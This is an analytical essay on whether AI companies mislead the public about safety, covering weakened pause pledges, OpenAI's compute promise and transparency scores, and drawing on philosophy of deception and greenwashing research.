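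When Anthropic announced that it was loosening its unilateral commitments, it wrote that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that other measures would need the whole industry. It also said it was making the change before reaching the higher danger levels at which the old commitments would have been hardest to keep. If Anthropic had come to think that it wouldn't pause alone, leaving the promise in place would have been much more misleading than removing it.

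There are good reasons to think that Anthropic's new policy is weaker. A promise to pause is only useful when pausing would set the company back, and a company in a close race is more tempted to neglect safety than one with a comfortable lead, which can wait. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. These reasons don't show that the company misled anyone about the pause in 2026, but readers of the announcement could have missed other changes. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this.

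Other developers have moved in the same direction. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Its seven expert reviewers described this as moving the goalposts, and the report recommends that Anthropic reverse its change. The institute campaigns as well as doing research, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The changes to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta frameworks can be confirmed without relying on the institute, because they are in the documents that Zhu compared.

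Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the companies has promised to go first, said what would trigger a pause, or said who would decide when it was over.

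### Did OpenAI break its promise of computing power?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

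That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the pledge differently, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. By that description, OpenAI could keep its promise even if that team had received less than 20%.

Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before, but the original pledge was only for research on controlling superhuman AI. "Safety efforts" could include much more, such as testing products before launch or filtering harmful content. Most people who admired the original pledge would feel misled if OpenAI spent the promised computing power on content filters. However, the four years don't end until July 2027, and the company could in principle have planned to spend most of the computing power later. The reports from 2024 are good evidence that the team didn't get what it expected,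 but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, partly because the promise didn't include a yearly schedule and outsiders can't see how the company divides up its computing power.

Intent is even harder to establish, because the later dispute is compatible with two explanations. OpenAI's leaders may have meant what they said in 2023 and then found that every team wanted the same chips, or they may have made the announcement mainly to attract researchers.

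### What happened to the White House commitments?

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that 16 companies had done what they promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, about five months before the study's cut-off date.

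A company got a zero if the researchers couldn't find enough evidence in its own publications, and most of the commitments didn't require it to publish any, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had excellent security but kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. Others on the list, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mostly aren't known for building frontier models, and the researchers say this commitment didn't suit every company that signed.

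The high scores may also be inflated. The researchers relied on what companies said about themselves, and some of the commitments were easy to meet. One of the 30 questions was whether the company "advances AI safety research", which a modest research programme could satisfy. OpenAI scored 83%, but it could have done so even if it had broken a more specific promise about how much computing power the research would get.

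The government had created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments, so the study mostly measured whether companies had shown evidence of keeping them. This is still useful to know, because a company that advertises a commitment but offers no evidence of acting on it is asking the public to trust it.

### Many commitments are too vague to break

A company can avoid breaking promises by making vague ones, like the "may consider" clauses that Stelling and colleagues found in most of the twelve safety frameworks they scored. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

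The gap was largest for governance. Half or more of the companies scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and her co-authors concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies for internal planning than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account.

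Their scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company could ignore a detailed framework or have careful staff despite a thin one. The Future of Life Institute looked at a wider range of evidence, including a company survey, and its reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. OpenAI got a C+ and xAI a D. The institute criticised xAI because its procedures didn't link crossing a danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model. It also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

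### Companies have disclosed less in some areas

Outsiders need information to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their data, models and effects on society. The average score was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

The drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much less companies disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new questions and made several old ones harder. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, but part of those declines could also be due to the new questions.

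Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it didn't, even though it was one of the highest scorers for transparency. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other firms and may have less to lose from disclosure. For safety claims, the most worrying gap is in testing. Companies often published results without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a developer could keep a promise to publish its safety evaluations and still leave readers unable to judge them.

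## Can a company mislead without meaning to?

Zhu counted silent changes to safety frameworks but did not conclude that anyone had meant to hide them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can deceive someone by accident, and their distinctions also apply to a developer's announcements. The question is harder for companies, because the person who writes an announcement may not know what the people who ran the tests know.

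### One sentence, four speakers

Suppose a developer runs its new model 1,000 times against a simulated company network to test whether it can break in. The developer decided beforehand to count even one complete break-in as a dangerous capability. The model breaks in once, and the software logs this correctly, but someone copying the results into a summary table enters that run as a failed attempt. The developer then announces that "our tests found no dangerous capability".

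Four different people could have written this sentence:

- The liar has read the log and knows that the model broke in.
- The reckless speaker hasn't read the log. She has serious doubts, because a colleague has warned her that parts of the summary look wrong, but she publishes the sentence anyway.
- The negligent speaker trusts the summary and never compared it with the logs.
- The careful speaker compared 200 of the 1,000 rows, chosen at random, and they all matched. Her check would have caught a widespread problem, but it had an 80% chance of missing a single wrong row.

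Readers form the same false belief in all four cases and face the same risk if they connect the model to their own networks. All four speakers want readers to believe the sentence, as people usually do when they announce something, but only the liar thinks it is false.

The other three differ in how much doubt they had and how much they checked. It isn't always clear where negligence ends. Someone could argue that the careful speaker was negligent too, because she should have checked all 1,000 rows.

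### Is deceiving intentional by definition?

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying. A person lies if she makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. Only the first of the four speakers meets all of these conditions.

A lie doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive the guards about where the man was. Someone who lies and isn't believed has also lied without deceiving anyone.

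Philosophers disagree more about deceiving. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Lewis and the Christians on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Thomas Carson and many other philosophers hold that deceiving has to be intentional, so they would say Steffi misled Paul but didn't deceive him. A developer can mislead people in the same way by using "safe" in a sense they don't expect.

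Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would say that Steffi deceived Paul. Their 1977 paper is called "The Intent to Deceive", but they thought deception could be unintentional. Under their definition, a person deceives someone by causing or allowing them to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss out on a true one.

| Speaker | Believes the sentence? | Lies? | Deceives, on the traditional definition? | Deceives, according to Chisholm and Feehan? |
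|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reckless | Has serious doubts | Not if she only has doubts | Not if she only has doubts | Yes |
| Negligent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Careful | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The negligent speaker and the careful speaker get the same answers in every column. Most people would blame the negligent speaker much more, but neither definition of deceiving explains why.

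The reckless speaker is hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Michael, who convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe, though he has no opinion about whether it is. Some philosophers think that Michael deceives her, and have broadened the definition of deception to include speakers who merely lack the belief that what they say is true. By this standard, a speaker who thinks there is a 70% chance that a safety summary is wrong deceives her readers, while one who puts the chance at 10% probably believes the summary and so doesn't deceive them. Yet a 10% chance could be far too high to keep quiet about if the model might be able to break into real networks.

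A person can also deceive by telling the truth. Suppose an outside researcher has shown a developer that its model can break into networks. The developer runs a few easy tests that don't involve networks, and truthfully announces that its tests found no dangerous capability. On the traditional definition this isn't a lie, because the developer believes what it said. Philosophers call it a palter. If readers conclude that the model can't hack, as the developer intended, the developer has deceived them.

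Chisholm and Feehan's definition of deception also includes silence. They would say that a developer that discovers the copying error and leaves the announcement up is deceiving people by omission, even if its author was careful. Their definition is less convincing when it covers people who never acquire a true belief, because a developer that publishes nothing about its tests leaves people ignorant without giving them a false belief.

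### What if the speaker doesn't care?

A fifth speaker might write the sentence without caring whether it is true. Frankfurt argues in *On Bullshit* that this indifference is the essence of bullshit. A liar has to pay attention to the facts to hide them, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a Fourth of July orator praises the Founding Fathers so that his audience will think he is a patriot, without much caring what they believe about American history. Someone could announce test results with the same indifference, mainly to make the company look responsible.

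A negligent speaker tries to report the results and does it badly, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent and isn't trying to report them at all. Bullshit can also be carefully worded. Frankfurt thought advertising and public relations were full of it, and that the people who produce it there often work hard to get every word right.

One way to tell whether a claim is bullshit is to ask whether the speaker would have made it even if the results had been different. A press officer might draft "our tests found no dangerous capability" before the tests are over, which is fine if she would rewrite it after a bad result. If she would publish it regardless, it is bullshit even if the tests turn out to support it.

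If a developer describes its safety tests without caring whether the description is true, and it happens to be true, readers end up with a true belief about the tests. A claim can therefore be bullshit without being misleading about the model. Frankfurt argued that bullshitters still necessarily try to deceive people about what they are doing, since they pretend to be describing the facts. So the developer does intend to deceive readers, but about its own interest in the truth rather than about the model.

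Frankfurt also thought that people can't avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they don't understand. A spokesperson who has an hour to answer a journalist's question about a technical test may be in this position, though she could say that she doesn't know.

### Whose mind counts in a company?

Suppose two researchers notice that the summary doesn't match the logs, realise that the model broke in, and record this in their team's files. The company's press officer, who has never seen these files, sincerely writes "our tests found no dangerous capability". She isn't lying, but it's less clear whether the company is.

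The answer depends on what it means for a company to believe something. The simplest account is that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. Most of the developer's employees have never looked at the logs, so on this account the company doesn't believe the sentence is false. A company could then avoid lying about almost anything by keeping the truth from most of its employees.

Many philosophers reject this account. In *Group Belief*, Lackey describes a widespread view that a group can believe something its members don't, and fail to believe something they do. On one version, a group believes whatever its members openly agree to accept as the group's position.

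The Oxford University Press blog post *Group belief* uses a slightly fictionalised example to show what is wrong with the view that agreeing on a position is enough for a group to believe it. All the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither very addictive nor harmful. On this view, the company would be stating its sincere belief in its advertisements, when it is obviously lying. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, argues that such cases aren't decisive. Still, an account of group belief is flawed if it lets a board turn a lie into an honest statement by taking a vote.

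Jennifer Lackey proposed an alternative, as Dunn explains in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of her 2021 book of the same name. In her account, a group believes something if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe it; and
2. their reasons, taken together, are not substantively incoherent.

Operative members are those with authority over the matter in question. For the results of a hacking test, they are presumably the testers and whoever approves the model's release, not the press office. If the two researchers make up most of this group, the company believes its announcement is false.

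That doesn't yet make the company a liar, because Lackey also requires the group to intend to be deceptive. She does allow a group to lie when none of its members lies. According to Dunn, her reason is that a group can authorise someone to speak for it but not to believe things for it. But it is hard to find that intention in this example. The press officer believed what she wrote, and the researchers may not have known about the announcement. The company would have such an intention if an executive knew about the break-in and kept it from the press officer so that she would write something reassuring.

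To distinguish group lies from honest mistakes, the philosopher Säde Hormio argues in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (2022) that an honest statement by an expert organisation can't conflict with what the organisation knows, or with what its relevant subgroups believe, unless the organisation gives a coherent reason. Not every member has to share this knowledge. If three members of a 50-person choir have the job of arranging its concerts, and only they know the provisional dates for autumn, the choir still knows them. Similarly, the company knows about the break-in once the researchers have recorded it where their colleagues would look, but probably not if one researcher only has a private hunch.

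Hormio gives the example of the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said in 2019 that climate change wasn't the most important environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had been writing something quite different for years. She concludes that the agency lied, whether or not its head believed what he said. Her example isn't ideal, because ranking one crisis above another depends partly on values. A company that denies its researchers' test found anything contradicts them much more directly.

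But unlike the head of the agency, the press officer doesn't know she is contradicting anyone. Hormio counts it as an intentional group lie when spokespeople knowingly set aside what the group knows, and treats incompetent or negligent spokespeople separately. To tell lies from mistakes, she suggests looking at how far the statement departs from what the group knew and how often the group repeats it. A large gap is a reason for suspicion, but repetition is weaker evidence than she allows. Press offices reuse old sentences all the time, so one undetected mistake could appear in twenty announcements. Repetition is much stronger evidence if the researchers complained after the first announcement.

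#### A doubt that never reaches the press office

Suppose the researchers think there is only a 20% chance that the summary hides a successful break-in. Then, on all of these accounts, the company doesn't believe that its announcement is false, so it isn't lying.

A person who had this doubt and published the sentence anyway would be reckless. Here the researchers have the doubt and the press officer makes the statement. It seems more accurate to call the company negligent than to combine their states of mind and call it reckless, since nobody in the company was reckless. A reasonable developer would make sure that its press office checked with the testers first. If managers knew that the press office never asked, and preferred it that way, they would be reckless.

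Companies may therefore know themselves less well than people do. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) argues that Lackey's view makes groups uniquely prone to this, and that it may also let them escape the accusation of lying, which she was trying to prevent. On her view, a company could believe that its announcement is false without anyone who speaks for it being aware of that belief.

#### Honest reviewers can approve a claim that none of them accepts

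A company can also go wrong when everybody shares what they know. Suppose its rules allow it to publish "our tests found no dangerous capability" only if the tests covered all the dangerous skills, the testers got the model to do its best, and the model failed every test. Three reviewers vote:

| | Covered all the dangerous skills? | Got the model's best performance? | Model failed every test? | Publish? |
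|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company counts the votes on each condition, all three pass and it publishes the sentence, even though the reviewers would unanimously refuse if it asked them directly whether to publish.

This is an example of the "discursive dilemma". List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain that majority votes on connected questions can be inconsistent even if every voter is consistent. They had already proved that no method of combining people's judgments can always avoid this while meeting certain minimal conditions. So a company can't solve the problem by changing its voting system unless it gives up one of those conditions.

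If the company counts the votes on each condition, it publishes a sentence that all three reviewers think it shouldn't publish, although nobody lied or hid anything. Some philosophers would say that the company believes the conditions for publishing are met, because this follows from what the majority accepted. On Lackey's account, the company doesn't believe this, because no operative member does. Lackey objects to the first view partly because a group could keep changing its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn replies that a group might have written the rule into its charter because it sincerely thought the rule was reliable. Similarly, a developer that chooses its review procedure before seeing the results is more plausibly acting in good faith than one that chooses it afterwards. But once the reviewers notice that none of them would approve the sentence, it is hard to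 call publishing it an innocent mistake.

### Do people see intent because they disapprove?

Outsiders can't see what a company's employees believed, so they often guess at its intentions from what happened. Their guesses may depend partly on how bad they think it was.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same, except the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

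Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories, he foresaw the side effect and cared only about money.

Knobe ran a second experiment with 42 people to see whether the result was specific to companies and pollution. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers there, knowing in one version that this will move them into the enemy's line of fire and in the other that it will move them out of it. In the first version, 77% thought he had intentionally put the soldiers in danger, but only 30% in the second thought he had intentionally taken them out of it. Across both experiments, people gave the characters who caused harm an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, and those who helped only 1.4 out of 6 for praise. People who gave more blame or praise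 were also more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53.

Much later research has found the same asymmetry, and researchers now disagree mostly about its cause. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. If the first kind is right, people may be using "intentionally" correctly when they apply it to harm that someone foresaw and ignored. Otherwise, something else, such as a wish to blame the chairman, may be affecting their answers. Knobe suspected that blame was involved, but a correlation can't show whether people blamed the chairman because they thought he acted intentionally, or thought he acted intentionally because they blamed him.

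If a company's false safety claim leads to a disaster, people will probably be quicker to call it deliberate than if nothing happens, even if employees knew the same things in both cases. But the chairman in Knobe's experiments knew about the harm in advance, so he is most like the reckless speaker or the one who doesn't care. Knobe didn't test whether people also see intent when someone fails to foresee the harm, as the negligent and careful speakers did. His stories were also about causing physical effects rather than false beliefs.

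### Should the charge require intent?

The best reason to require intent is fairness to people who make honest mistakes. Carson argues that a liar invites people to trust her and then betrays that trust. The careful speaker also invited trust, but she did what she could to deserve it. Critics who accuse her of deceiving the public treat her like the liar, and her reputation doesn't benefit from her having checked the 200 rows.

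An accusation of deceit also affects how much people trust a company's other statements. If the liar wrote the announcement, readers have reason to distrust the company's other announcements, even on unrelated subjects, whereas if the careful speaker wrote it, they should mainly worry about other summary tables. Critics who don't distinguish the two will make readers either too suspicious of honest companies or too trusting of dishonest ones.

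On the other hand, a customer whose network gets hacked is harmed just as much if the speaker was sincere. Speakers' intentions are also hidden, and speakers often have good reasons not to reveal them. If critics had to prove intent before calling a claim misleading, many false claims would stay up while people argued about intent.

Requiring intent could encourage companies to stay ignorant. If the press office never talks to the testers, its staff will rarely know that an announcement is false, so they will rarely intend to deceive anyone. A company that makes its staff share bad results would be easier to accuse of lying than one that doesn't.

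These arguments don't really conflict, because fairness matters for deciding whom to blame and whom to trust in future, and the harm to readers matters for deciding whether to correct the sentence. The company should correct it in all four cases.

### Do two words settle the dispute?

Carson's distinction between misleading and deceiving resolves much of this question. If "misleading" describes the effect on the audience and "deceptive" also requires intent, all four speakers made misleading statements, but only the liar was clearly deceptive. A company can therefore mislead people without meaning to. Someone who denies this may just be using "mislead" to mean "deceive", as many people do in ordinary conversation.

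Other philosophers use the words differently. Jennifer Saul, for instance, contrasts lying with misleading, which she treats as trying to create a false belief with true words. Used that way, "misleading" implies an intent to deceive.

The words "deceptive" and "misleading" also don't separate all the cases. "Misleading" applies to both a negligent speaker and a careful one who misleads people anyway, although only the negligent speaker did anything wrong. Philosophers who reserve "deceptive" for intentional cases can still disagree about whether a reckless speaker deceives, because some think a deceiver must believe the statement is false, while others require only that the deceiver not believe it is true.

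Words like "deceptive" are least helpful when people in a company know different things. A critic who calls the company's announcement deceptive has to decide whose beliefs and intentions count as the company's, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to do that. The critic would tell readers more by saying that two researchers had recorded a break-in, that the press officer hadn't seen their note, and that nobody had told her to ask.

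## Can reputational and commercial incentives alone produce misleading claims and harm?

An honest mistake can make a model look too dangerous as easily as too safe, but incentives can push a company's mistakes in one direction. If staff catch the mistakes that make a model look dangerous but not the ones that make it look safe, the company's claims will be too favourable even if nobody lies.

Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, sort the pressures on companies into three levels. External pressures come from regulators, campaigners, customers, investors and competitors. Internal ones come from a company's bonuses, its ethical climate, its slowness to change and how well its departments communicate. Individual managers are prone to optimism and impatience, and tend to make each decision in isolation. Delmas and Burbano took these drivers from earlier research on management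 and psychology and didn't measure how much greenwashing each one causes. Their list is a good guide to how an AI developer could come to make misleading claims, but not to how often this happens.

### Ten honest tests and one announcement

Suppose ten teams at a developer each test the same safeguard, which does nothing. Every test is honest, but each has a 20% chance of giving a favourable result by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A team with a favourable result tells the press office, and the company announces that the safeguard passed its test.

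The successful team ran a proper test and got a good result, so it believes the safeguard works. The other teams find their results disappointing and move on. The press officer has seen only the good result. Nobody has tried to mislead anyone, but the announcement is nearly worthless as evidence.

A company's announcement that its safeguard passed a test is weak evidence if many teams ran the test and the company reports only successes. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the safeguard has a 50% chance of working. A safeguard that works would pass the test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 20% of the time. If only one team tested it, a pass should raise her estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. But if ten teams tested it independently, the company would almost certainly have a success to announce if the safeguard worked, and would have an 89% chance of one if it didn't.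 Her estimate should then rise only to 1/(1 + 0.89), or 53%.

| Teams testing the safeguard | Chance of at least one lucky success if it does nothing | What the reader should believe after one announced success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% likely to work |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

The reader sees the same announcement in every row and doesn't know how many teams there were. The innocent explanation also holds only if nobody has seen all the results. A manager who looks at all ten results and sends only the good one to the press office knows what she is leaving out.

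Companies publish selectively about the environment. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, describe an American government programme that let electricity companies report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, participating companies reported reductions while their total emissions rose, whereas companies outside the programme reduced theirs. The reports were legal and could all have been accurate, because a company could report only its successful projects. Similarly, the cruise company Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only three of its 26 ships had the system, all of them sailing in Alaska, where the law was strict.

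A company can also publish a lot and still leave out what matters. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes firms that disclose relatively harmless environmental effects to appear transparent. An AI developer could do the same by reporting at length on rude language and only briefly on cyberattacks.

### When is it worth hiding a failure?

Lyon and Maxwell built a mathematical model of a company that can hide bad news but can't lie. The company has two activities. Each succeeds with probability *r*, which adds *u* to the company's value, or fails, which adds a smaller amount, *d*. The manager has probability θ of learning each outcome, and then decides what to disclose. Investors can verify whatever he discloses, but they can't tell whether he is holding something back. He wants them to value the company as highly as possible.

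If he reports only a success, a campaign group investigates. With probability α it proves that he hid a failure and runs a campaign that costs the company *P*. His decision depends largely on the ratio

η = α*P* / (*u* − *d*),

which is the expected penalty divided by the most he could possibly gain by hiding the failure.

The difficult case for the manager is when he knows about one success and one failure. Say that a success is worth 100 and a failure 0, and that *r* and θ are both 0.5. If he discloses both, investors value the company at 100. If he reports only the success, they have to guess whether he is hiding a failure or doesn't know how the other activity turned out. With these numbers, it is twice as likely that he doesn't know, in which case the company is worth 150 on average. So investors value the company at ⅔ × 150 + ⅓ × 100, or about 133.

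Hiding the failure therefore gains him 33 before any penalty. If he has a 10% chance of getting caught and the campaign would cost 200, the expected penalty is 20, so he hides it. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected penalty is 60, and he discloses both results.

The investors in this model know that some companies hide failures, so they value every company that reports a single success at 133. That is still 33 too much for a company that is hiding a failure, which is worth 100, and 17 too little for an honest company that knows only about a success, which is worth 150 on average.

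Companies with middling prospects are the most tempted to hide failures. If investors already expect a company to fail, it gains a lot by announcing a success and loses little by admitting a failure. If they expect it to succeed, it gains little by announcing a success.

The model shows how incentives can lead a company to mislead people with true statements, but not that this can happen without intent, because the manager knows about the failure and keeps quiet so that investors will overvalue the company. Lyon and Maxwell say that greenwashing isn't "disinformation", because the company doesn't send false messages, but many people would still call this manager deceptive. The ten teams are a better example of how incentives can lead to people being misled when nobody is trying to deceive them.

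Real managers also have more options than the manager in the model, who can only disclose or stay silent. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) notes that managers in newer models can use vague or ambiguous language instead.

### Checking only the bad news

People often hold evidence to a lower standard when it supports what they want to believe, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. A researcher who gets an alarming safety result the week before a launch will probably look for a bug in the test, but she may not look for one if the result is reassuring.

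Suppose a company tests 100 safeguards, of which 50 work, and bugs reverse 10% of the results in each group. Five good safeguards then appear to fail and five useless ones appear to work. The researchers recheck every failure and correct those five mistakes, but they don't recheck the successes. The company then reports that 55 safeguards work, and every remaining mistake is in its favour, though the researchers sincerely believe they have been careful. Anthropic's survey about automated research had a similar weakness, because the company followed up with the five people whose answers suggested danger.

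Delmas and Burbano cite a survey in which 80% of new entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, and a third put the chance at 100%. Yet on average they gave similar businesses a 59% chance. They had little reason to lie, since overconfidence could cost them their own money.

Delmas and Burbano use optimism mainly to explain why managers underestimate the risk of getting caught, but it could also affect what managers believe about the product. The leaders of an AI company have often spent years telling investors and recruits that they can build powerful AI safely, and they would find it painful to conclude that they can't.

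### What happens when a safety measure earns rewards?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it. A commenter on Scholl's post traced both greenwashing and safetywashing to this law. Customers and employees can't observe safety directly, so they reward signs of it, such as a published framework or a large safety team. Companies then have a reason to produce these signs whether or not their systems are safe.

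Incentives can have the same effect inside a company. Eastern Airlines rewarded staff for punctuality and punished them for delays. Critics blamed this policy for the falsified maintenance records that led to indictments in 1990. The people who falsified the records presumably knew they were false, but whoever designed the policy may have wanted only punctual flights.

Rewards can also produce false claims without anyone falsifying a record. Delmas and Burbano expect that managers with quotas for green publicity would take short cuts when checking it, or "look the other way" if they had reason to doubt it. A manager who skips a check because she is busy may fully believe the claim, but one who avoids a colleague for fear that he might spoil the announcement has doubts and is reckless.

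The law can even undermine attempts to prevent safetywashing. Dan Hendrycks replied to Scholl that his group had introduced "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire for researchers who claim that their paper makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Another commenter said the sheets reminded him of the safety forms he had filled in as a psychology student, when most students ran the experiment they wanted and then adjusted the form just before the deadline. He worried that the sheets would make researchers write about safety even if they had nothing to say.

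One of Hendrycks's employees replied that researchers were already making such claims to funders in conversation, where nobody could examine them, and that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack. He suggested requiring the sheets only from researchers who say their paper is about safety or who want safety funding. This seems right if somebody reads the sheets critically, but if funders only check that every box is filled in, the sheets will make weak work look more respectable.

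### Promises that never reach practice

Bob Dudley became chief executive of BP after an explosion at the company's Macondo oil well in 2010. The media later criticised him for doing "little but talk about improving safety". Delmas and Burbano suggest that he may have intended to change the company but found that a large organisation changes slowly. If so, he believed what he said, but employees carried on much as before while the public thought BP was getting safer.

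This is decoupling, the gap between an organisation's stated policy and its conduct, but it needn't begin as an attempt to impress outsiders. A chief executive can announce a policy in good faith before staff have the money or instructions to carry it out. Poor communication can have the same result. Delmas and Burbano describe "inadvertent greenwashing", in which a marketing department overstates how green a product is because it hasn't spoken to the people who developed it. Zhu's figures on unannounced changes to safety frameworks are also compatible with such explanations, though these may not account for every change.

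Impatience can also lead people to break promises they made sincerely. People tend to give much more weight to immediate costs and benefits than to future ones. Suppose a manager gives all future costs and benefits half weight. A safety programme would cost 100 next year and bring benefits of 150 the year after. Today the cost feels like 50 and the benefit like 75, so she promises to do it. A year later, the cost feels like 100 and the benefit still feels like 75, so she puts it off. She may sincerely promise the same programme every year and never start it.

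Eventually she should notice this. A manager who makes the same promise for the fifth time has good evidence that she won't keep it, and it becomes harder to believe that she expects to.

### The most confident company wins

Companies copy their competitors. The Swiss bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report found that it lagged behind other banks in making public commitments. Delmas and Burbano expect companies to imitate green claims too, for fear of falling behind. An AI developer may think "industry-leading safety" is a meaningless phrase and use it anyway, because leaving it out would look like an admission that it lags behind its competitors.

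Competition can also favour mistaken companies over accurate ones. If five developers each offer a model that gives dangerous advice in 3% of difficult conversations, their honest estimates of this rate might be 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The average is correct, but a customer who wants the safest model will choose the company that estimates 1%, a third of the true rate. Sales to such customers will then give that company more money to advertise its estimate.

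This can happen even if none of the five companies cares about winning, because customers choose among them. It will matter less if customers understand that the lowest of several uncertain estimates is probably too low, or if the companies all use the same test.

### How a false belief does harm

A misleading claim does little damage if nobody relies on it. The most direct harm occurs when people take risks they would otherwise have avoided, for example if a bank gives a model access to its customers' accounts because it believes the model can resist hidden instructions. People may also neglect other precautions. If the bank thinks the developer has solved the problem, it is less likely to limit what the model can do.

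#### Misdirected work and money

The commenter on Scholl's post who had left a well-paid job for AI policy work wrote that he had been trying to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety", with only a strenuous argument for how it would help. He added that most people he spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making the same mistake. He compared this work to banning plastic straws, which lets people feel they are doing something about climate change while the main causes continue.

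Another commenter objected that straws are clearly a tiny part of the climate problem, whereas policy could have a large effect on AI. Early policy work can also have indirect benefits, such as training people who later become influential. This is a fair objection to dismissing the whole field, but false claims could still lead someone to choose a worse job within it.

Investors can make the same mistake. Delmas and Burbano warn that without reliable information, funds that want to invest responsibly can't judge companies correctly. If the funds find out they have supported the wrong companies, people may stop trusting responsible investment altogether.

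#### Weaker rules

Reassuring claims can also reduce the demand for regulation. General Electric advertised its environmental work in a campaign called "Ecomagination" while lobbying against new clean air requirements. In a comment on Scholl's post, jimrandomh predicted that safetywashing would hinder attempts to get politicians or the public to pressure AI companies. He doubted that the claims would fool a smart person who examined them. Legislators have many other things to think about, however, and may not spend enough time on a claim to notice that it is misleading.

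He also thought safetywashing would help some AI researchers live with doubts about their own work. If he is right, a company's staff are an audience for its safety claims, and the people best placed to notice a problem may have a motive to believe those claims.

### Careful companies can lose even if nobody lies

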